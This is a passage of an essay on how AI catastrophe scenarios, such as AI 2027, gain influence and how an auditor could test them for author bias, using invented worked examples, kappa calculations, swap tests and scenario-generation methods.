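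A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* makes a stronger claim, that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* help to bring about the race they describe. That would be performativity, but the belief that the US and China are rivals is too widespread to trace to two texts. A more distinctive idea would be easier to trace. If a government adopted a rule that had appeared only in *AI 2027*, and its officials' notes cited the scenario, that would be good evidence that the scenario had influenced the decision.

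### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got far more attention than most scenarios do. His warning had 24.1 million views when the news site Zeteo reproduced it. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

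Support also came from outside the company. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged, and rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on these risks and would welcome more attention to them, but the number of views is easy to check.

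Coxon's influence is easy to overstate. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a few hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had wondered publicly whether things were moving too fast. The post can't have prompted Clark's remark, and both men may have been reacting to what they saw at work. An executive's call for a slowdown also doesn't show that anything has slowed down.

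The warnings also reached Washington, where effective altruists already had enemies. In 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. In February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Claude, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism.

The fellowships may affect how warnings spread, though they have no bearing on whether the warnings are true. A donor who funds both some of the authors and some of the officials' advisers could get a scenario taken seriously in government even if few officials shared the fear at first.

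### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics often complain that such warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the headline of a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

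The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

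Only one number in the last three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if the stories distracted people. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. In the first study, extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms as well, which is the opposite of distraction. In the third, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

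This is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or lost jobs, at least straight away. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a reader can worry more about everything, but a minister has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open whether such stories affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

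*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the institutional charge into two steps. For the charge to hold, talk of extinction must increase hype and investment, and the hype must then draw effort away from present harms. A rival explanation for the first step is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk. To test the second, a researcher could count parliamentary questions, newspaper articles and grants about algorithmic discrimination for a year before and after Coxon's post in September 2026. If those counts fell while the counts for extinction rose and those for other technology topics held steady, the critics would have a much better case.

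Extinction stories may also be poor at getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. In various polls, about 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranked AI low among the problems facing society. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for regulation, so they have good reason to find out which messages work. But a message test can't show whether anyone would turn up to a protest. They wrote before Coxon's post, which shows that a warning of extinction can at least hold the public's attention.

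### Whose fears decide what spreads

Readers decide which scenarios to pass on, so a scenario could become famous because it matches the fears of investors, officials or journalists, even if its author had different fears.

The Citrini memo fits this explanation. Its readers owned the shares it named and often had the kind of job that disappears in its scenario. A year earlier, Kulveit and colleagues had described how automation could reduce both wages and the influence of consumers, and nobody blamed them for a fall in share prices. But van Geelen also had the most popular finance newsletter on Substack, so a duller memo from him might still have reached more readers than an academic paper.

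Officials also bring their own fears. In September 2026, on a Christian podcast, Vance answered a question about the end times by describing "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). That idea didn't come from *AI 2027*, which doesn't mention spirits. Journalists need a good story, and a frightening memo and a furious reply each provide one. Lichtenberg called Citrini's scenario "scarily plausible" on a Monday and was reporting a rebuttal of it by that Thursday.

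The reach of Coxon's post is harder to explain by readers' fears alone. Americans worry more about jobs than about runaway AI, yet millions of them read his warning about extinction. It probably mattered that he had just given up a job at the company he was criticising.

The Citrini case can't separate the two explanations, because investors wrote the scenario for other investors. Researchers could test them with an experiment. They could write a memo in which either product managers or warehouse workers lose their jobs, and sign it as either a fund manager or a trade union economist. They would send the four versions to investors, officials, journalists and union members, and count how often each group forwarded each one. If investors forwarded the product manager memo more and union members the warehouse worker memo, whoever had signed it, readers' fears would explain most of the difference.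 If every group forwarded the same memo more often when the fund manager had signed it, the author's position would matter more.

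## How to test a scenario for its author's bias

Anyone with two assistants and a few hundred volunteers could test whether an author's social position has influenced a scenario. The test has seven steps, most of which come from other fields.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Record who wrote the scenario, who paid, and why | Disclosure rules and positionality statements |
| 2. Choose the texts by a stated rule | Systematic reviews |
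| 3. Have two people code the roles without knowing the authors | Content analysis |
| 4. Compare the roles with an independent list | Research on television news, adapted to scenarios |
| 5. Swap one actor and compare how plausible each version seems | Survey experiments |
| 6. Change one assumption at a time | Sensitivity analysis of computer models |
| 7. Look for a real difference that explains the gap | Ordinary scientific caution |

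Nobody seems to have combined these seven steps before, so the sequence and some of the checks are untested. The checklist by Bareis and colleagues covers part of step 1, but only one reader answers its questions.

Suppose the story of the technician in Central Asia is one of 40 that an American pandemic institute has published, and a critic accuses the institute of putting its villains abroad. The institute, the people in the audit and all their numbers are made up for this example.

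### 1. Record who wrote it, who paid, and why

The auditor starts by writing down each scenario's authors, their employers and funders, its purpose and its intended readers. For example, two American virologists wrote the technician's story to persuade Congress to pay for vaccine research. The institute's main donor owns shares in the company that gave away the AI model.

The auditor then uses these facts to write down predictions before anyone codes the stories. If the critic is right, the stories will have too many foreign villains. If the authors' profession shaped the stories, there will be a medical rescue, and if the donor's shares did, nobody will blame the company. An auditor who skips this step could find a motive for any villain once the stories are coded.

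An auditor should question a scenario's funders as well as its authors, because the names on the cover may not show everyone who shaped it. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their report, and they thank both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the economy slowly, for their comments. They also describe how OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, though the mathematicians who contributed knew neither fact at the time. The disclosure came only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

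Authors could also write a positionality statement, a short account of how their background may have influenced their work. Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues that these statements help readers see how other assumptions might have led to other conclusions. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) recommends them for research on responsible AI, but says they needn't reveal demographic or other sensitive details. The list of questions in *Improving transparency in conservation social science research* may be the most useful model for scenarios. It covers whom the work should serve and what it might leave out or misrepresent.

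Critics say positionality statements reveal too much or achieve too little. *Positionality and Its Problems* argues that people's accounts of their own biases are distorted by the same biases, that science reduces bias through open competition rather than disclosures about researchers' lives, and that such disclosures undermine the norms that keep research impartial. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, objects that researchers can confess their privilege, feel innocent, and leave funding and authorship unchanged. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, warn that declaring one's place in a hierarchy can reinforce it.

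These are good reasons not to rely on the virologists' descriptions of themselves, but much weaker reasons not to record who paid them, since other people can check that. An auditor can address the worry about impartiality by hiding the record from everyone who codes or judges the stories. But an audit that leaves out race, sex and class can't test claims about them. To test those claims, an auditor will have to ask authors for those details in confidence.

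### 2. Choose the texts by a stated rule

The auditor needs a rule for choosing texts that would lead someone else to the same ones, because a critic who picks the technician's story for its foreign villain has already decided the result. The rule could be to take every story on the institute's website since 2024 in which a person or group deliberately releases a virus. Suppose this rule selects the 40 stories.

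Auditors should also report any exceptions. Stix and colleagues chose most of their 130 works by topic but added some because the literature they were reading mentioned them. This is a sensible way to find obscure texts, but authors often cite people they know, so it can also make a small circle look like a whole field. Auditors can mark such additions and check whether the results change without them.

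### 3. Have two people code the roles

Two coders then read copies of the stories with names, logos and acknowledgements removed. Each one independently records who or what poses the threat, who is harmed first, who comes to the rescue and who is conspicuously absent.

Hiding authors' names from coders matters because labels can affect how coders classify a text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration, with party names attached at random. Coders were more likely to class a statement as pro-immigration when it was attributed to the Greens. Mainstream party labels had no effect, and the results suggest that coders relied on labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

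AI coders would be cheaper but have the same weakness. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models and found that they used party labels too. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. All four gave lower ratings when the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, which scored one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and at zero when the author was "a person from China". Newer models may behave differently, but removing the names takes almost no effort.

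A coder who follows the subject will recognise *AI 2027* even without its title. The auditor can ask the coders to guess who wrote each scenario after they finish coding, then check whether those who guessed correctly coded it differently from those who didn't.

The coders also need a rule for stories with several culprits. Stix and colleagues sorted their concrete scenarios by outcome because most had several causes, which were largely impossible to separate consistently. In the technician's story, the threat could be the technician, whoever stripped out the safeguards, or the company that gave the model away. One workable rule is to code the person who takes the last deliberate step before the harm as the threat and list earlier culprits in a separate column.

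Suppose the coders classify the 40 villains as follows.

| | Coder B: foreign | Coder B: American | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: foreign | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| Coder A: American | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

They agree on 36 of the 40, or 90 per cent. But they would agree on some stories even if they coded at random, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

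Coder A chose "foreign" 65 per cent of the time and coder B 60 per cent. By chance, both would choose it in 0.65 × 0.60 = 39 per cent of stories, and both would choose "American" in 0.35 × 0.40 = 14 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 53 per cent, and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.79

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would accept 0.79, though the usual cut-offs are only conventions. The coders then discuss the four stories they disagreed on, still without knowing who wrote them, and settle on 24 foreign villains, or 60 per cent.

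Kappa can be misleading when a role is rare. Suppose two coders each find one story that blames the institute's donor, but pick different stories. They agree on 38 of 40 stories, or 95 per cent, but chance agreement is slightly above 95 per cent, so kappa is just below zero. For rare roles, it is better to publish the disputed passages and let readers decide.

High agreement also doesn't mean the codes are right. Two American coders might both class an American with a Kazakh surname as foreign, so it would help to have one coder from Central Asia.

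### 4. Compare the roles with an independent list

Researchers who study American television news have compared the race of suspects on screen with the race of people in arrest records. An auditor can do something similar with a comparison set:

share ratio = actor's share of the scenarios / actor's share of the comparison set

Suppose the auditor finds a list of 50 real attempts to make or use biological weapons, and 15 of the perpetrators, or 30 per cent, were foreign. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, so foreigners are twice as common among the villains in the stories as among the perpetrators on the list. With samples this small, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.3, but the result still seems to support the critic.

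The list could be wrong, however. Suppose its compilers used American newspapers, which reported all 35 American attempts but only a quarter of the foreign ones. Foreign attempts then made up 60 of the 95, or 63 per cent. The ratio falls to 0.60 / 0.63 = 0.95, and the apparent bias disappears. A list from an intelligence agency that mainly watches foreigners could miss American attempts and hide a real bias. Two lists whose compilers probably had different blind spots are therefore better than one. If the ratio is above 1 on both, the finding is more credible.

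The two best-known collections of AI risks also have limitations. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so it will miss harms that journalists don't hear about. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from published frameworks and papers, so comparing a scenario with it mostly shows whether the author agrees with other authors. If they all share a bias, the ratio will be close to 1. The repository's main scheme records whether a human or an AI causes a risk, but not the human's nationality or job, so it couldn't settle the critic's accusation.

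The ratio can't be calculated for unprecedented disasters, because it would require dividing by zero. No AI has yet taken over a country, for example, so the share of AI takeovers in any list of real cases is zero. In such cases, the auditor has to compare the scenarios with ones that authors in other positions wrote for the same brief.

### 5. Swap one actor

In the swap test, the auditor rewrites the story so that the technician lives in Ohio. The technician still loses his job, uses the same free model, works for four months and releases the virus in an airport with as many international flights. Each judge reads only one version, chosen at random, and rates its plausibility from 0 to 100.

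Judges who saw both versions would probably guess the purpose and give them the same score. Researchers who study double standards avoid this by giving people parallel questionnaires. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found that American students judged similar actions differently depending on whether the United States or the Soviet Union took them. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) found the same double standard among American and French-Canadian students, though more strongly among the Americans. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a related task in which experimenters vary the source of a foreign-policy proposal to see whether people discount it when it comes from an adversary.

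A third group of judges should read a version that doesn't name the place. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests AI models with pairs of countries in fixed templates and includes a set with the country names masked for comparison. Suppose 100 people judge each version of the technician's story.

| Where the technician lives | Average plausibility |
|---|---|
| A Central Asian city | 48 |
| A city in Ohio | 36 |
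| An unnamed city | 46 |

The named versions differ by 48 − 36 = 12 points, with a margin of error of about seven if individual ratings vary widely. *An Unclear Gap* (Roush and Sood, 2026) found that Americans rated identical economic figures about five to ten points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party. Compared with the unnamed version, the Central Asian setting raises plausibility by only two points, whereas Ohio lowers it by ten, so these judges seem more inclined to excuse Americans than to suspect Central Asians.

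The scores reveal the judges' biases, which may not be the authors'. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), people reviewed differences in how AI agents treated social groups. They sometimes accepted differences that matched familiar portrayals and questioned ones that didn't. To learn more about the authors, the auditor could recruit American and Kazakh virologists as separate groups of judges. If only the Americans found Ohio implausible, the authors' nationality would be a better explanation.

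A bigger difficulty is that changing the city also changes what the judges assume about other things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed this with 3,080 Americans who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Those told it was a democracy were more likely than those told it wasn't to imagine a rich, Christian, mostly white ally of the United States. Any difference between the groups in support for an attack might therefore have come from those beliefs.

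The same thing could happen with the technician. Judges may assume that laboratories in Central Asia have weaker security, in which case the 12 points partly reflect that assumption. The auditor can check by asking every judge how well guarded they thought the laboratory was. If the answers differ between versions, the swap has changed more than it should.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

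- Telling people to treat the story as abstract did not help.
- Adding details mostly fixed beliefs about those details and closely related ones.
- Describing an accident that decided the matter worked best. In their version, an assassin's bullet either killed a president, which led to a dictatorship, or only wounded the president, and the democracy survived.

In the technician example, the auditor could add that one company owns identical laboratories in both cities and assigns staff to them at random. This should make beliefs about the technician's training and the laboratories' locks similar for both cities, but not beliefs about the local police.

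Swapping a foreign state for a domestic company is harder still, because judges will assume that a state has spies and an army, while a company has lawyers and shareholders. To hold means and motive fixed, the auditor would have to give both the same computers, staff, secrecy and fear of a rival. After enough of these additions, the company may no longer resemble any real one, and judges might mark the scenario down for that.

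### 6. Change one assumption at a time

The next step is to find out which choices the ending depends on. The Sussex researchers changed several of World3's assumptions at once, which showed that collapse wasn't inevitable but didn't show which change had prevented it. Changing one assumption at a time takes longer but shows the effect of each.

| Assumption in the story | Changed to | Does the ending survive? |
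|---|---|---|
| The technician lives in Central Asia | He lives in Ohio | Yes |
| He releases the virus out of resentment | It escapes by accident | Yes |
| He uses a free model | He tricks a paid one | Yes, unless the company notices |
| He needs four months | He needs five years | Perhaps not, since someone might catch him |
| The vaccine comes from California | It comes from India | Yes |
| The vaccine arrives late in the year | It arrives six weeks earlier | Yes, but with far fewer deaths |

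The last row can make a big difference. If the death toll was doubling every three weeks, a vaccine that stopped the deaths six weeks earlier would have cut the toll from 40 million to about 10 million.

Authors' social position can most easily influence details that don't affect the ending, such as the Central Asian city, because they can choose these freely. Readers should ask for evidence for details that do affect the ending, such as the four months, whoever the author is. A biased choice of city wouldn't change the danger from free AI models, but it would matter to a government that used the story to decide which countries' technicians to watch.

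Forecasts in scenarios can be sensitive to a single assumption. Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes to one estimate, of how efficient biological brains are, can move a well-known forecast of AGI by decades. Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines better than people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A scenario's date should therefore come with a definition of the event it refers to.

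Changing one assumption at a time can miss assumptions whose effects depend on each other. Paying the model might not save anyone if the company's monitoring had also failed. After testing single changes, the auditor should try changing a few pairs of assumptions that could plausibly fail together.

### 7. Look for a real difference

Before calling a pattern biased, the auditor has to check whether foreigners have more opportunity or motive. Suppose 80 per cent of people with the necessary training and equipment work outside the United States. If everyone in that group were equally likely to attack, 80 per cent of the villains should be foreign, and the institute's 60 per cent would be too low. The critic's accusation would then fail, although it looked strong when the scenarios were compared with the newspaper list.

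But suppose the auditor also notices that none of the 24 foreign villains is from western Europe, where a third of the foreign technicians work. We would expect about eight. If the stories were independent, the chance of finding none would be

(2/3)²⁴ ≈ 0.00006

or about one in 17,000. This exaggerates the evidence, because the same few authors wrote the stories and the auditor might have been just as struck by the absence of another region. Nobody predicted this pattern in step 1, so it needs testing on a new set of stories. There may also be a good reason for it, such as tighter controls on laboratories in western Europe. If those controls turn out to be no better, the institute will have some explaining to do.

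The auditor should treat the donor's shares with the same care. Suppose 30 of the stories involve a free model, and the company that released it is not at fault in any of them. The authors may sincerely believe that whoever removed the safeguards is at fault. The auditor could check 30 similar stories from authors without such a donor. If the company were at fault in ten of those, the donor would be a much more likely explanation.

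### The same test on a reassuring scenario

Here is another invented scenario, this time from an economist at a trade association for American AI companies.

> By 2035 AI has caused no disaster. About a hundred people have tried to make a virus with its help. Most gave up, and the AI companies' monitoring systems caught the rest. Patients are glad that Congress rejected a licensing law in 2027, because it would have delayed three cancer drugs.

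The record shows that the association's members pay the economist's salary and that the intended readers are members of Congress who will soon vote on a licensing law. The auditor therefore predicts that companies will be the rescuers and regulators the obstacle. The auditor's rule yields 20 such stories. The coders agree on the rescuer in 18 of them. Both choose a company in 14, and neither does in the other four. Each coder chooses a company 15 times, so chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent and kappa is about 0.73. After discussion, they agree that a company is the rescuer in 15 of the 20 stories, or 75 per cent.

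A list of 60 foiled attacks includes 15 foiled by companies, or 25 per cent, so the share ratio is 3. But companies may block suspicious users without telling anyone. If they foiled another 45 attacks this way, their true share is 60 out of 105, or 57 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

The swap test replaces the companies with government inspectors who have the same access to users' conversations and catch the same attackers. Judges give the company version 58 and the government version 49. An auditor who thought a 12-point gap worth investigating in the technician's story should investigate this nine-point gap too. As before, the auditor has to ask whether the judges imagined that the companies had better engineers.

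Changing the assumptions weakens this story more than the technician's. The ending requires all hundred attempts to fail. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that all would fail would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it would be about 90 per cent. The economist therefore needs evidence for the 0.1 per cent figure. A catastrophe story requires only one attempt to succeed, which makes it possible but not necessarily likely.

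Companies can see how people use the models they host, but not the models people download. Inspectors usually can't see how either kind is used. The economist's choice of the companies as rescuers is therefore reasonable for hosted models but looks much more like wishful thinking for downloaded ones.

### Errors to expect

Fair authors will sometimes fail the test. A real difference in opportunity, a lopsided list or a swap that changes the judges' other beliefs can each look like bias. The brief can too, because any author would describe foreign threats if a defence ministry asked for them. An auditor who compares 15 possible actors in each of four roles should expect about three of the 60 results to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

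The test will also miss some biased authors. If the authors, coders, judges and compilers of the list all share a social background, they may all overlook the same actor, and every result will look normal. Small samples hide moderate biases. Published stories don't show what the institute rejected. An author who knows about the test can pass it by giving the villains a wider range of nationalities without changing the rest of the plot.

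Suppose an auditor tests 100 authors, of whom 20 are biased. If the test detects 70 per cent of the biased authors and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the fair ones, it will flag 14 biased authors and 12 fair ones, so almost half of the flags will be wrong. Six of the 74 authors who pass will also be biased. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask an author for earlier drafts and the evidence behind a choice, but it is weak grounds for publishing an accusation.

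## How to correct the bias

An auditor who finds a biased choice can ask the author to change it, but changing the villain in one story does little to correct the bias in a collection of 40. Reformers have proposed bringing in different authors, generating scenarios by a systematic method, examining a story's assumptions, and using language models to stand in for people who are not included. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on AI catastrophe scenarios, so most of the evidence comes from business, transport and other kinds of planning.

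### Bringing in other authors

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue for changing who studies catastrophe. Both worked at research institutes in the field, at Oxford and Cambridge respectively. They say the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism and longtermism with the belief that the best future contains the most total happiness. That approach affects what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's early definition, existential catastrophes include both extinction by nuclear war and a fair, sustainable world that lasts a billion years without major technical progress. Most people would probably not put these two futures in the same category.

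The choice of threat actor also affects the remedy. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined technologies that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, and discussed making everybody wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Such a tag might catch the technician, but Cremer and Kemp point out that armies, technology companies and powerful states create many of the dangers and often control the surveillance too.

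Cremer and Kemp want the field to recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve its policy recommendations. They rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. That result holds only if every member is reasonably competent and they all agree on what counts as a better answer, and people who argue about AI often don't agree on that.

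Diversity improves an estimate when people's errors cancel out. Suppose the technician would need 12 months to make his virus. Two virologists guess six and eight months, which averages seven. If they add a laboratory manager who guesses 19, the average becomes 11, which is much closer. If they instead add a novelist who guesses 60, the average becomes about 25, which is further off than the virologists' original seven.

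Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to reject dangerous policies, because voters would suffer the consequences. This incentive protects only people who have a vote. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. An assembly in Ohio might likewise accept a policy that moved the danger to Central Asia. One critic noted that the paper also doesn't explain how to include future generations, who can't attend an assembly.

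Cremer describes the paper's reception in the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper had more than 20 reviewers and went through 28 versions. Some people tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. In the replies, one commenter wrote that whoever had warned about offending funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the head of another grant-maker expressed interest in funding critiques. Others thought the paper covered too much and made claims without arguing for them.

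If both accounts are right, researchers were censoring one another to please funders who hadn't asked for it. A promise in a comment thread is a weak remedy, and a list of the critical projects the funders have since paid for would be a better one.

### Workshops and citizens' assemblies

Inviting the public to write scenarios is more common in other fields. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) reports that participatory scenario planning has become more widely used in climate change work. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) adds that indigenous and local approaches to the future are often missing from research and from the work of international organisations. For AI, the studies in which news consumers and developers wrote about everyday harms are a start. Belgium also gathered 60 randomly chosen residents in 2024 to discuss AI,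 but it asked them for recommendations rather than catastrophe scenarios.

Organisers tend to invite people they can easily reach. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) describes a collaborative exercise on where that field might go. One of the paper's authors was from the Red Cross movement, but seven of the nine with a university affiliation were at British universities.

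Random selection avoids this problem but may miss the people whose knowledge a scenario needs. If one person in 500 works at an airport, the chance that a random panel of 60 includes none of them is

(499/500)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.89

The institute that published the technician's story would therefore have to invite airport cleaners deliberately. Showing them a finished draft would be tokenism, because the villain, the victims and the rescuer would already be chosen, and the cleaners could correct little more than the draft's description of the terminal's ventilation. They should join before anyone chooses a villain, be paid, and have the right to publish their own version if they disagree.

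Scenario writers who aren't virologists won't know how to grow influenza. Virologists can answer their questions and check whether each step is possible, but a virologist who rejects an idea should have to write down why. Otherwise the experts could reintroduce their original choices as technical corrections.

A diverse panel can also adopt the organisers' fears if the organisers write its briefing. In *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) gave people high-threat or low-threat versions of a briefing about an organisation, such as a zoo, and found that very small changes could bias their thinking. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* (Crawford, 2023) reports similar effects in nine studies on three continents. An organiser could give several groups different briefings and compare their stories. If the villain changes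 with the briefing, enlarging the groups won't remove the bias.

### Listing the combinations

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, makes authors consider combinations that wouldn't have occurred to them. They list the dimensions of a problem, write down several values for each, form every combination of values, and strike out those that contradict themselves. Here is a small grid for an AI catastrophe.

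| Threat actor | Means | Rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| A technician | A home-made virus | An AI company |
| The head of that AI company | Secret loyalties in the government's AI | The national government |
| The AI itself | A cyberattack on the power grid | A local hospital |

Three values in each of three columns make 27 combinations. An analyst might strike out four pairs:

- The technician has no access to the government's AI, which removes three combinations.
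- The company can't rescue people from its own head, which removes another three.
- A hospital can't undo secret loyalties, which removes two more, since the third has already gone.
- A hospital can't stop a cyberattack, which removes three.

That leaves 16, including the technician's story and one in which the head of the company releases a virus and a local hospital contains it.

The second strike is doubtful, because the company's employees might turn against their boss. If that is possible, three combinations return and the total rises to 19. An author who works for the company might not see this, or might not want to. Bias can enter through the strikes, but critics can challenge each one because it is written down. Bias in the choice of rows and columns is harder to spot. This grid, for example, has no column for the first victims and no row for a government that attacks its own citizens.

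The method also produces far too many combinations. The technician's story contained seven choices, and four values for each would make 4⁷ = 16,384. Somebody then has to pick a few, as the experts did when they voted on the British government's scenarios.

### Letting a computer search

Polyscene, a program that three computer scientists described in October 2026, automates more of this work. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, start with a model of the subject, which lists the actors, what each one wants, what each can do, and what must be true before they can do it. The analyst also sets a budget, meaning the greatest number of events in a story. The program then works as follows:

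1. It searches for chains of events that the model allows within the budget.
2. It rejects chains that contradict themselves, contain actions without a motive, change nothing the client cares about, or end as the client already expected.
3. It groups the remaining chains by how they end, and returns one for each ending.

It therefore covers every ending it can reach, but not every route to it.

In one trial, the model covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. These countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With five events, Polyscene reached eight endings, which put five of the pairs at war. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

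Five pairs picked at random would have had about a one in 45 chance of including all three. But Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States in 2021, so a newspaper reader would have done better than chance. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test.

The program's story about Ukraine has a more serious fault for anyone who wants to correct bias, because it makes Ukraine partly responsible for Russia's invasion. In the story, Russia makes demands, Ukraine asks Iran for support and then threatens Russia, and Russia attacks. The ending is right, but Polyscene keeps only one route to each ending, and can return a different one when it runs on several processor threads. A reader therefore shouldn't treat its account of who provoked whom as a finding, and an auditor would want several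 routes to the same war.

Polyscene also can't generate anything that its model leaves out. In a second trial, about shipping, the model had no railway, so it couldn't show Maersk moving cargo across Panama by rail in 2024. It also missed the factories that stopped work that January after ships avoided the Red Sea, because that chain needed more than five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect all the analyst's choices. If an analyst of AI risk forgot to include companies releasing AI models carelessly, no run would show a catastrophe caused that way. But a critic could find that gap by reading the list of permitted actions, which is much easier than noticing what a novel-length scenario leaves out.

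### Looking beneath the story

Adding villains doesn't help much if every story assumes the same kind of world. To expose such assumptions, the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah introduced causal layered analysis in 1998, which divides an account of the future into four layers. The table shows the technician's story at each layer, beside an alternative that starts from a different metaphor, the deepest layer, and works up through the other three.

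| Layer | In the technician's story | In an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Litany, the visible events | A bitter man releases a virus and 40 million people die | A virus escapes and 2,000 people die |
| Social causes | Job losses and a free AI model without safeguards | Weak public laboratories and slow warnings |
| Worldview | Advanced countries protect the world from dangerous individuals | Countries depend on each other's health services |
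| Myth or metaphor | The barbarian at the gate | A village with one well |

A government that thinks about the well instead of barbarians might pay for a laboratory in Central Asia rather than surveillance of technicians. Neither metaphor is evidence about how a virus would spread, and the lower death toll needs its own justification.

The lower layers are the weak point, because a clever analyst can read a barbarian myth into almost any story. A simple check is to give the same ten scenarios to several analysts who don't confer. If they name different myths for the same scenarios, their findings reflect the analysts more than the authors.

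German vision assessment stays closer to claims that people can test. Armin Grunwald and other specialists in technology assessment developed it largely in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. It examines what a picture of the future is doing in present-day politics, in three stages. Here they are for *AI 2040*, the plan in which America and China delay superintelligence together:

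1. Analysis separates what the plan claims to know from what it values. It claims that inspectors could find almost all the world's AI chips. It values a safe delay highly enough to leave most countries without a real vote.
2. Evaluation asks how well founded each part is. For example, a friendly country could hide some chips and see whether inspectors found them. The lack of a vote needs a moral argument instead.
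3. Management puts the results into public debate beside rival plans, such as one in which every country votes.

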